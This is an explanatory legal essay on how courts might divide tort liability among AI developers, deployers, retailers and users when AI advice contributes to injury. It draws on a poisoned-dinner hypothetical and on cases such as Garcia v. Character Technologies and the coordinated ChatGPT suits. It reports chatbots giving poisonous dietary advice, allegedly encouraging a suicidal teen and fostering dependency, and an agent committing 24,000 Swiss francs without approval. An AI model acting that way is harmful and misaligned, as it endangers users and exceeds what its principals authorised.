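# Dividing responsibility when AI advice and other people's acts together cause harm

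## The parties, an invented example and the questions a court asks

Tort law lets an injured person claim compensation for a civil wrong, called a tort. A tort need not be a crime, and most are accidents. More than one person often contributes to an accident, as when a driver speeds in a car whose brakes a mechanic repaired badly. Advice from an AI system adds more parties: one company trains the model, another may offer it to the public, a shop supplies what the advice calls for, and a person acts on the advice. If someone gets hurt, a court has to decide which of them must pay, and how much.

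Courts have decided few such cases so far. For English law, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a detailed opinion in July 2026, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. A group of barristers drafted it for the taskforce, an industry-led body under a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos. The opinion covers unintended harm and concludes that existing English law can generally deal with harm from AI without a new regime. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons note in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* that the opinion binds no court, but they expect it to influence judges.

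The developer is the company that trains an AI model and makes it available. The deployer puts the model into a service and offers that service to users. The retailer, which may be an online marketplace, sells or hands over the physical object that causes the harm. The user asks for the advice and acts on it. The injured person may be the user or someone who never used the software. The taskforce worked with a different list, which Whittaker sets out in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*: data providers, foundation model developers, application developers, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties. That list has no retailer because it covers the supply chain of the software, not of the goods. We include one here because advice usually causes physical injury only through some object.

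One company can fill several roles. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT, so it is both developer and deployer. Microsoft, by contrast, deployed a Bing chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish developer from deployer. A company with its own model, shopping assistant and store would hold three roles.

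### A poisoned dinner guest

Suppose a nutrition app runs on a general-purpose model that another company trained. A user who wants to eat less table salt asks the app for a replacement. The answer names a chemical for cleaning swimming pools and includes no warning. The user orders a tub from an online shop that sells the chemical for use in pools. The user believes the answer and cooks dinner with the chemical. A guest who knows nothing about the app or the chemical eats the dinner, becomes seriously ill, and loses $1,000,000 in medical costs and earnings.

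Something close to this has happened. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a man of 60 who consulted ChatGPT about his diet and then replaced table salt for three months with a chemical he had bought online. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and stayed three weeks before he recovered. His doctors never saw the conversation. When they put a similar question to an older version of ChatGPT, the reply included the same chemical and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to terms under which the service is not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. The man had harmed only himself. The invented example adds a guest, so that one person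 trusts the advice and another suffers from it, and assumes that a record of the conversation survives.

The guest would have gone home unharmed if any one of the four steps had not happened. If the developer had not supplied the model, the app would have had no answer to display. If the deployer had not offered the app, the user would not have read that answer. The shop could have refused the sale, and the user could have left the tub shut. (The example assumes that no other model, app or shop would have filled the gap. That is seldom true in real cases, which makes cause harder to prove.) Each of the four therefore caused the whole injury, not a quarter of it. A court cannot decide how to split $1,000,000, or whether all four should pay, by counting causes.

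### The questions in order

A court asks the same series of questions about each party the guest sues. A "no" to any of them normally ends the claim against that party and leaves the other parties in the case.

A court first asks whether the party owed the guest any care. Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken, and it is a tort only where the law required care. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes summaries of US law known as Restatements, which courts are free to follow or not. Under its Third Restatement, as Whitfield Law's *New Duty and Causation Analysis* reproduces it, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care, and courts may make exceptions for whole classes of cases. The Arizona Supreme Court declined to adopt this rule in 2018, in *Quiroz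 v. ALCOA*, where the defendant had won on summary judgment, before any trial, because it owed no duty to the man who fell ill. In the salt example, the user plainly owes care to a guest at the table. A developer has more room to argue that it owes the guest no care, because it has never heard of the guest and sells access to a model with many other uses.

The guest may have a second claim, in strict product liability, which covers harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. The court asks whether the thing was a product and whether the defendant supplied it. The tub of chemical is a product. Whether an app or its answer can be one depends on where the guest sues. Whittaker explains that the English statute probably covers AI only when it is built into physical goods, while the European Union's revised directive covers software.

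The court next asks whether there was a breach or a defect. A party is in breach if its conduct fell short of reasonable care. A company that sells nutrition advice and has never tested whether its app recommends poisons could plausibly be in breach. A defect is a fault in the product. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a passage of the Third Restatement that recognises defects of manufacture, of design, and of instructions or warnings. A contaminated batch from the chemical factory would have a manufacturing defect. An app without any check for toxic substances might have a design defect, and the missing caution in its answer might be a failure to warn. In American law, the test for design and warning defects is often close to a test of reasonable care, so strict liability helps the guest a little less than its name suggests.

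A breach matters only if it was a factual cause of the harm. Under the ordinary "but-for" test, it was a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Courts use a substitute test when this one does not work. To apply the but-for test, a court imagines the party acting carefully rather than being absent. Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence* frames the question as what would have happened if the defendant had done what a reasonable person would have done. In the example, the user would not have been poisoned without the sale. But if the shop's only fault was a small warning label, and the user trusted the app so completely that a large label would have made no difference, then the shop's carelessness was not a cause of the injury, even though the sale was.

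The court then considers the scope of liability, also known as proximate or legal cause, which limits liability to the kinds of harm that made the conduct wrongful. Recommending a pool chemical as food is careless because it could poison someone, so poisoning falls within that scope. If the courier delivering the tub ran over a neighbour's foot, the deployer would not have to pay for the injury. The delivery would not have happened without the app's answer, but the risk of a broken foot is not why chemicals should be kept out of recipes. A superseding cause is a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. If the user had found out that the chemical was poisonous and served it to the guest on purpose, the companies would argue that the user's decision was a superseding cause.

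The court then divides the loss among the parties still in the case. Comparative fault reduces a claimant's compensation by the claimant's own percentage of fault, which would matter here if the guest had read the label on the tub and eaten the dinner anyway. Under joint and several liability, the guest can collect the whole recoverable loss from any one liable party, which helps if the user cannot pay and the deployer can. Under several liability, each liable party pays only its own percentage, and the guest bears any share that an insolvent party cannot pay. A party that has paid more than its share can claim contribution from the others who are liable.

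The guest has to prove most of this. Julia Smakman, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, works through a similar imaginary claim for CEPA, a policy institute. She finds that claimants in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union would all struggle to obtain the company's evidence, prove that the chatbot caused the harm, and establish how safe a chatbot should be. The revised EU directive eases the first two problems, since a judge may order the company to disclose technical information and, in a very complex case, may require the company to prove that it is not liable.

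### Cause, blame, liability and guilt

"Responsible" can mean that someone contributed causally, deserves moral blame, owes compensation or has committed a crime. Nguyen and colleagues had to teach some of these distinctions to the mock jurors in their experiment, and used the example of a retired man who loses $100,000 in benefits to identity theft. He made the theft possible by living to retirement age, but that wasn't careless. He once cheated his sister out of an inheritance, which was blameworthy but had nothing to do with the loss. He also published his Social Security number online, and only this counts as fault for the loss, because it was careless, the thief used the number, and theft was a foreseeable result.

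Blame and legal liability also differ in the salt example. If a second guest noticed the tub and kept quiet, most people would blame that guest severely, but American and English courts generally do not hold a bystander liable for failing to warn. Conversely, a chemical maker that carefully inspected every batch can still owe compensation for a contaminated one it missed.

Ordinary people separate cause from blame too. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants to read about a bank hacking and rate a person and an AI system on scales from 0 to 100. When the person ordered the hacking and the AI carried it out, the AI scored about 62 for causing the loss but only 47 for blame. When the AI gave the instructions and the person did the hacking, which is closer to advice, the person scored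 above 80 on both scales and the AI about 57. When the AI said only to make money and the person chose the crime, the AI scored roughly 25. These hackers knew what they were doing, so a cook who believes that the powder is safe might well be judged less harshly.

In a criminal case, the state must prove the accused's guilt beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a civil claimant only has to show that something is more likely than not. Carelessness alone is seldom enough for a conviction. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), negligence in the UK becomes criminal when the disregard for other people's lives and safety is grave enough to deserve punishment as a crime. The user in the example could owe the guest a great deal of money and still fall far short of criminal negligence.

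### Where the machine's share goes

The AI system is not a legal person, so it owns nothing and nobody can sue it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that an AI agent "can owe nothing", so someone else must owe the duty. The software's owner is not automatically liable for its errors in the way that an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs. That doctrine, vicarious liability, requires a wrong by a person, and Whittaker reports the taskforce's view that no one can be vicariously liable for the AI itself. An employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

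Some people still blame the AI system. Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 American participants short accounts of accidents involving generative AI and asked them to divide fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Of the 190 whose answers passed the attention checks in both cases, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked for a new division of fault. Three participants had first given identical figures in a case about a leaked manuscript: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One moved the AI's 15 points to the deployer. Another divided them among the other parties roughly in proportion to their original shares, which left the victim with 12%. The third raised the victim to 25% and the user to 45%, and cut the deployer to 30%.

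Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 73% shifted at least some of its share to the victim or the user. That figure includes people who scaled up everyone's share. After allowing for scaling, 27% of the answers still shifted blame towards the victim or the user. The participants were graduates answering alone online, without lawyers or fellow jurors, so the percentages may not carry over to a courtroom. The shifting of blame probably does, and it can leave the victim with less money, because compensation is usually reduced when the victim is partly at fault, and a user who is held responsible may be unable to pay.

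### Advice and autonomous action

An AI agent carries out a task in steps it chooses itself, using tools such as a browser or a payment account. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, recounts a newspaper report about a man who asked an agent to find him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, without any human approving that step. The nutrition app's answer, by contrast, has no effect until somebody orders the tub and cooks. Yao describes interactions like the one with the app as those in which the AI determines what to do and the human decides how, and whether, to do it.

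The taskforce treated human misuse and autonomous action differently. As Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) summarises it, a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse, just as a knife manufacturer is not generally liable for a stabbing, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company should have prevented the misuse. For harm that an AI causes autonomously, liability is "highly likely" unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. An honest user who follows bad advice fits neither description. Someone who picks up a knife knows what knives do, whereas the cook is mistaken about the very thing the app was there to explain. The app did not cause the harm autonomously either, because the cook seasoned the food.

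*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) says that with ordinary generative AI, responsibility typically falls on the user, who steers and selects the output. It gives the example of a person who has ChatGPT draft a contract that turns out to contain errors. This view is persuasive when the user can check the work, but much weaker when people ask the AI because they can't check the answer themselves.

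The user's choice therefore matters at nearly every stage of the guest's claim against the companies. A developer can argue that it owed no duty of care to strangers whom someone else decided to feed. Any of the companies can argue that this user would have ignored a warning, or that putting pool cleaner in a stew was so odd that no one who acted earlier should be liable. If these arguments fail, they can ask the court to assign a large share of the fault to the user. If an agent instead buys the chemical and loads it into an automatic cooker, the companies have no such decision by the user to rely on. Yao notes that a California statute, AB 316, bars those who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence, which limits how far the companies could blame the agent.

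## Whether AI advice can be a defective product

The poisoned guest's lawyers would rather call the nutrition app a defective product than a badly run service. Under strict liability, they would not have to prove what the deployer's staff did wrong, mostly from documents that the deployer holds. They could also sue every business that sold the product on its way to the user, including shops. Strict liability can protect people who did not buy the product. Florida's Supreme Court extended it to foreseeable bystanders in 1976, and a dinner guest is an easily foreseeable bystander when an app suggests a recipe. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides, adds that courts have awarded punitive damages in some product cases.

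All this applies only if there is a product. The revised EU directive counts software as one, but in the United States the answer varies by state, and courts start from tangible things. The Second Restatement's examples include a car, a water heater and a chair. The Third adds items such as electricity when people distribute and use them in much the same way as goods. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, writes that courts have typically viewed software as a service. For this he cites a 1984 dispute over taxing punch cards, which is weak authority on who should pay for an injury.

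### The mushroom guide and the flight chart

In 1988 two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both became so ill that they needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book, and lost. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that strict product liability covers a physical book but not the ideas in it. The judges feared that people would stop sharing what they know if they had to pay for every error, however careful they had been. They also rejected the negligence claim because a publisher has no duty to check whether its authors are right.

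Ten years earlier the same court had treated a printed sheet as a product. *Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1981) arose from an airliner crash near Las Vegas. Jeppesen's chart showed the approach to the airport from above and from the side in two drawings of the same size, but one covered 15 miles and the other 3, so a pilot who assumed a single scale could misjudge the descent. The court upheld a finding that the chart was defective even though its figures were correct. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) the court held Jeppesen liable for a chart based on a faulty procedure written by the government. That ruling helps the guest against a deployer who says the mistake came from someone else's model.

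The judges in *Winter* compared a chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. They said software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

The content of the app's answer closely resembles that of the mushroom guide, since both present something poisonous as food. If the same sentence had appeared in a printed diet book, *Winter* would probably defeat the strict liability claim. But the answer was used more like the chart, because the user typed in a particular need and received an instruction to carry out. The cook had nothing to compare, whereas a mushroom picker still has to compare the guide's picture with what is in the basket.

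Personalisation helps the companies because it makes the advice look more like a service than a product. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), another federal appeals court stressed that Jeppesen mass-produced its charts, and contrasted them with plans or data prepared for one client. A dietitian who gives one patient bad advice is ordinarily liable only for carelessness. Perhaps nobody else will receive the exact answer that this user received, but no dietitian considered his case. The answer was put together by software that the deployer offers to everybody.

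The app is therefore more plausibly a product than the answer is. A publisher finishes its fact-checking before it sells the book, so the fact-checking is not part of what the reader buys. An app's checks are part of what the deployer supplies, and they run, or fail to run, every time someone asks a question. But a lawyer can redescribe almost any wrong answer as a missing check, and if courts always accept that redescription, *Winter* will no longer apply to AI.

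It seems more sensible to classify the software by what it was offered to do. A general chatbot explaining the French Revolution resembles a library, while the same model in a diet app is closer to an instrument. A federal court in California took a comparable approach to social media in 2023. It declined to classify whole platforms and instead considered whether each challenged function was a product.

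### Defects in something that varies

A language model builds an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece from candidates with different probabilities. Most services leave some randomness in the choice, so the same question can produce a list of herbs one time and a pool chemical another. Suppose the app recommends the chemical in 1 of every 10,000 answers to the salt question.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as glass in one bottle of beer. The guest would prefer to call the bad answer a manufacturing defect, because then nobody has to propose a better app. *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (Stone, 2026) describes a lawsuit against xAI over sexualised images that its chatbot allegedly made from a woman's photographs. The plaintiff pleaded a manufacturing defect as well as design and warning defects. The companies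 reply that every user gets the same software and that the variation is part of its design. This reply is probably right about the salt answer. A manufacturing claim would fit better if the deployer had installed a corrupted copy of the model or accidentally left a safety filter switched off.

The remaining possibility is a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. People know that chatbots make mistakes, so a diet app that miscounts calories might surprise no one, but hardly anyone expects it to recommend poison, even once in 10,000 times. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, rely on this test in their lawsuit against OpenAI. However, California courts apply it only to products that people can judge from everyday experience, and OpenAI could argue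 that judging the safety of a language model requires expertise.

The other test weighs risk against utility. In the Third Restatement's version, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. In an invented example, users ask the salt question a million times a year and the app recommends the chemical in 100 of its answers. If one in 50 of the users who receive those answers acts on them, two people are poisoned, with harm of $1,000,000 each. An automatic check against a list of toxic substances would catch 95 of the 100 answers and cost $200,000 a year, including the cost of blocking harmless answers by mistake. Leaving out the check would save the deployer $200,000 but expose other people to $1.9 million of additional harm, which is difficult to defend.

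Now suppose the deployer had installed the check, and the guest's dinner came from one of the five answers it missed. The answer and the injury are the same as before. The guest probably loses under the risk-utility test, unless an expert can propose an even better design, but may win under the consumer-expectations test. The choice of test therefore matters more for AI advice than for a chair, because a company can make a model safer without making every answer safe. California allows either test, and once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. Florida's Supreme Court kept the consumer-expectations test in 2015 and refused to make every claimant prove an alternative design.

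The guest need not explain why the model produced the bad sentence in order to propose an alternative design. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) raises a further doubt about such designs. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a generative model chooses one word over another. If nobody programmed the bad sentence, it may be unclear what the company should have programmed instead. An expert could still test the proposed check by putting the question to the app 10,000 times with it and 10,000 times without it, and comparing how often the bad sentence appears, provided that the deployer has kept the version that the user consulted. If the sentence appears only about once in 10,000 answers, the expert would want many more runs.

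A product has a warning defect when it lacks reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A notice under every answer that AI can make mistakes gives the user very little information about pool chemicals, and the guest never saw it. A specific warning would help, but an app that could recognise the chemical well enough to add one could usually have withheld the recommendation. General notices can still help companies in court. A Georgia court gave OpenAI summary judgment in a defamation case in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT's disclaimers meant that no reasonable person would take the output as fact, according to Quinn Emanuel. But defamation depends on what a reader would believe about someone, so the ruling is a poor guide to cases where a user was invited to follow dietary advice.

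### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product was about companionship more than instructions. It involved Character.AI, Character Technologies' app for talking with imitated or invented characters. The company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had earlier developed language models at Google.

According to Megan Garcia's complaint, her son, Sewell Setzer III, began using the app in April 2023, aged 14, when it was rated suitable for children of 12 and over. He became attached to characters from *Game of Thrones*, exchanged romantic and sexual messages with them, and paid for a subscription. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents confiscated his phone. He found it five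 days later and wrote to one of the characters, which urged him to come home to it. He died by suicide soon afterwards. The complaint alleges that he was not mature enough to understand that the character was not real.

Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google for strict liability, negligence and wrongful death, among other claims. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in an order signed on 20 May 2025. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim, so she made no findings of fact.

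Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Judge Conway separated the allegations about content, such as the sexual messages and the characters' remarks about suicide, from those about design. The design allegations were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. She held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Her main Florida authority was a trial court's decision in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), where a man hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the app had distracted the driver. She also cited a magistrate judge's recommendation about the dating app Grindr, which no district judge had adopted when that case ended.

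The distinction between an app's design and the ideas it expresses is sound for a missing age check but weak elsewhere. The human mannerisms alleged as a design defect, for example, consist largely of words, such as "uhm". Judge Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, but that reasoning concerns cause and could apply to almost any chatbot conversation. The title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* goes further than her order, which left claims about the ideas themselves outside strict product liability, as *Winter* had.

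Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app. Under Florida law, the supplier of a component is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm. The supplier is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product, and the integration made that product defective and so caused the harm. Judge Conway thought it insufficient that Character.AI used technology similar to a model Google had described publicly. But Garcia also alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised computing services. The judge found these allegations sufficient when combined with the allegation that the model's human manner made the app defective.

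The judge also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly assisted in the wrongdoing, because Google's researchers had allegedly warned about the dangers of such models. A Google spokesperson told Law360 (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*) that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it.

If the developer in the salt example only sold access to a general-purpose model, it is in a stronger position than Google was. A component isn't defective merely because a customer could put it to a dangerous use. The guest would have to show either that the model itself was dangerous, perhaps because it recommends poisons in many different apps, or that the developer's engineers helped adapt it to act as a nutritionist. *Garcia* gives some support to the second argument, although Judge Conway cited an earlier case in which a company that designed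 car seats with the carmaker had not done enough to be liable on this ground.

She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and the case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, which Garcia had agreed to drop. In July 2025 she refused to certify the order for an early appeal. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury tested the allegations and no appeals court reviewed the line between design and expression.

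### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

The same argument is now before a California court on a much larger scale. Plaintiffs in seven lawsuits against OpenAI asked for a single judge to manage their cases together with Raine's. OpenAI supported the request, while the Raine family and the bank representing the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her, opposed it. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted coordination for twelve cases, recommended San Francisco as the site, and paused challenges to the pleadings until a coordination judge took over (*Order Re*, 2026). The proceeding is called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431, though the title does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product.

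In March the Judicial Council of California agreed to coordinate ten product liability actions involving ChatGPT (Mealey's, *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT*, 2026). By 1 December the coordinated proceeding, before Judge Ethan Schulman, had grown to 33 cases (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). One plaintiff is the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026. Eight state attorneys general separately sued OpenAI on 14 October, in lawsuits that Bernard and Hendrix (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026) describe as mainly about false claims of safety.

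The coordinated complaints mostly plead strict liability, negligence and wrongful death. In their petition, the first plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and designed it in ways that foster psychological dependency. The design features they listed were a memory that stores intimate details, human mannerisms, a tendency to agree with users and mirror their emotions, insistence on continuing the conversation, and constant availability. They also alleged a failure to warn.

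In filings quoted by National Law Review, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a "software-based service". In the Raine case, it also argues that the user misused ChatGPT. Judge Murphy's order decided how the cases would be managed but did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. Focal News still described that as a central question on 1 December.

The plaintiffs could lose on that question and still win their cases. In the coordinated California litigation over social media, Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled in October 2023 that the platforms were not products for the purposes of product liability, but she let a negligence claim continue. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes that verdict and argues that California should treat such features as products anyway. Judge Schulman does not have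 to follow Judge Kuhl's ruling, because she is also a trial judge.

Two other lawsuits in California state courts more closely resemble the poisoned dinner example. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that she died after ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Judge Conway's distinction is harder to apply here than in a case about dependency, such as a lonely teenager's complaint about how a chatbot kept him talking, because a patient who received one wrong schedule is complaining mostly about the information.

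### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Federal law may protect a company from liability for a defective product. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". The owner of a cooking forum can rely on Section 230 if a stranger posts a poisonous recipe there. Houston Harbaugh's *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters* predicted that Section 230 would be OpenAI's first defense in the Raine case.

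The obvious reply is that the companies' own software, not a third party, generated the app's answer, and the statute treats anyone even partly responsible for creating information as its provider. The companies can respond that the model recombines what other people wrote, or that the user's question prompted the answer. This might succeed if the app had copied a web page word for word, but it is weak when the model has produced advice that nobody posted. The deployer has a slightly better argument than the developer, because another company's model generated the advice. But the deployer would have to explain why instructing the model to act as a nutritionist did not make it partly responsible.

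Social media companies have a stronger claim to Section 230 protection than chatbot companies do, because their users write the posts. Yet according to Mekelburg's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*, Judge Kuhl has held that Section 230 does not bar claims about a platform's own design, as long as plaintiffs don't blame the company for allowing the content to exist. The chatbot plaintiffs have borrowed this focus on design, though they need it more to overcome the rule that ideas are not products than to overcome Section 230. Plaintiffs who get past Section 230 can still lose. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* cites a federal court in New York that dismissed claims about addictive gambling apps because the state's product liability law requires a physical injury. Some of the people suing OpenAI allege only psychological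 harm.

In its First Amendment defence, Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the characters' words, and that damages would restrict that right. Judge Conway allowed the company to assert its users' rights, but said that she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech. She relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which Barrett asked whether a human being has made any expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to a language model.

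This part of the order is the least convincing. If the right belongs to listeners, it is not clear why the lack of a human speaker should defeat it. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a candidate's tax plan has a strong interest in reading the reply, and a government that banned such replies would be interfering with political discussion. A better argument for the guest is that speech can still carry liability when people use it as an instrument. Jeppesen's charts also communicated information, and Jeppesen was still held liable for them.

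A duty to check recipes for poison would not suppress any opinion. The Habib complaint is harder, because part of it concerns "dark philosophical statements" about Stoicism, and a book of Stoic philosophy would be fully protected. Another part alleges that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services after the boy said he was thinking of suicide. OpenAI could change this behavior without removing any ideas from the model.

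## The care that developers and deployers owe

Even if a court decides that the nutrition app is not a product, the guest can sue in negligence, but must then show that a company owed a duty of care and took too little care. The deployer will find it hard to avoid liability as the mushroom guide's publisher did, because it has no outside author to rely on and presents its answers as instructions to follow. The developer has a better chance of avoiding liability.

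### What makes a company owe care

Courts distinguish between creating a danger and failing to remove one. A builder who digs a hole in the pavement owes care to people who walk there, while a passer-by who notices the hole usually owes them nothing. A company whose app recommends a pool chemical as food is like the builder, so it owes reasonable care unless a court finds a reason for an exception. In California, where dozens of plaintiffs are suing OpenAI, judges decide whether to make an exception by weighing factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), including the foreseeability of the harm, the closeness of the link between the conduct and the injury, and the burden a duty would place on the defendant.

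The deployer only had to foresee that people would ask a diet app what to eat, that a wrong answer could poison someone, and that people share meals, not this particular chemical or guest. Companies with general chatbots can't easily claim that health questions surprise them either. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), OpenAI itself has said that hundreds of millions of people consult ChatGPT about health every day. An advocacy group filed the complaint for the Florida pastor who blames ChatGPT for his delayed treatment.

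Control matters because a court can fault a company only for something it could have done differently. The deployer can filter the app's answers. The developer may never see the app, but it can retrain the model or cut off the deployer's access.

A company can owe a user more care because of what it knows about them. In *Paris v. Stepney Borough Council* (1951), the House of Lords held that an employer should have given goggles to a garage worker who had only one good eye, even if other workers could do without them. A company whose chatbot stores a user's medical history may be in a similar position. The pastor, Scott Winters, alleges that he uploaded X-rays and laboratory results, and that ChatGPT's memory feature kept details about him for later conversations. If no OpenAI employee read this information, a court would have to decide whether a company knows what only its software has processed,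 or whether it should at least have built the software to respond to it.

The care a company owes when it gives advice depends heavily on whether it invited people to rely on that advice. Under the Second Restatement, someone who carelessly gives false information is liable for the physical harm that results when another person reasonably acts on it, including harm to third persons whom the speaker should expect the action to endanger. The guest therefore need not have read the app's answer for the company to be liable, because the user relied on it and anyone who gives out recipes should expect people to cook for others.

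### The model company and the nutrition app

Most deployers of a general-purpose model write system instructions, a text that the model receives before each user's question. Suppose the nutrition company instructs the model to act as a friendly dietitian, answer confidently and avoid sending people to a doctor. If the model would have warned about the pool chemical without these instructions, the deployer has removed a safeguard and is the obvious defendant. If the model recommends the chemical even without them, the guest has a good argument that the developer should have caught the fault before selling access. Repeated tests with and without the instructions would show which is true.

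Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it on more examples. The nutrition company might use 5,000 cheerful conversations about recipes. Such training can weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests even when every example is harmless, so a deployer that doesn't retest the model is probably careless. A developer that sells the fine-tuning tool and knows about this effect should at least warn its customers. If the developer's own engineers did the fine-tuning, the developer can no longer describe itself as a distant supplier.

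Branding has more to do with users' reliance than with control. Users have less reason to rely on an app called Kitchen Chat for health advice than on one called Diet Doctor with a stethoscope in its logo. If the developer lets the deployer advertise a "medically tested" model under the developer's name, users rely on the developer too.

Monitoring changes what each company knows. Suppose that in March three users of other apps report that the same model has suggested pool chemicals as seasoning. Only the developer can see the pattern. By June, when the guest falls ill, the developer has had three months to correct the model or alert its customers, while the deployer has heard nothing. Leaving the complaints unread would not have protected the developer much, because a court also asks what a reasonable company would have found out.

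A duty that one company acquires in these ways does not cancel the other's. The nutrition company owes the guest care whatever the developer did, and it is in breach if it launched a diet app without testing it on common food questions. The developer probably owes care too if its unmodified model gives the poisonous answer to a plain question. Its case is strongest if the answer appears only after the deployer's fine-tuning, the developer had warned about that risk, and nobody had complained.

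### The English statement on developers and hospitals

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce drew a similar line between the two kinds of company in a statement published on 7 July 2026, after a public consultation in January and February. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, according to *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), an announcement by Turner's chambers, Fountain Court. The statement is not binding, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* points out that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

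The taskforce expects careless users, and careless developers of narrowly targeted applications, to be liable for foreseeable harm. It would count the nutrition company as an application developer. The company that trained the underlying model is unlikely in most circumstances to be liable for what Freshfields and Whittaker both call "unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses" of it.

The developer has a weak case that the use in the salt example was "unforeseeable", because food is one of the most common things people ask language models about. It has a stronger case that the use was "insufficiently tested". If the nutrition company skipped the tests, it is fair to hold that company responsible, since it chose the use and knew its customers. The exception is much less convincing if the developer itself failed to test the kind of dietary question it knew people were asking.

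The more a system can do without human input, by contrast, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does in autonomous mode, according to Pinsent Masons' summary of the statement. The taskforce adds that much depends on the system's limitations and on how closely someone supervised it, or should have. This makes sense as a rule about care, because a developer that knows nobody will read an answer before the system acts on it has to do more of the checking in advance.

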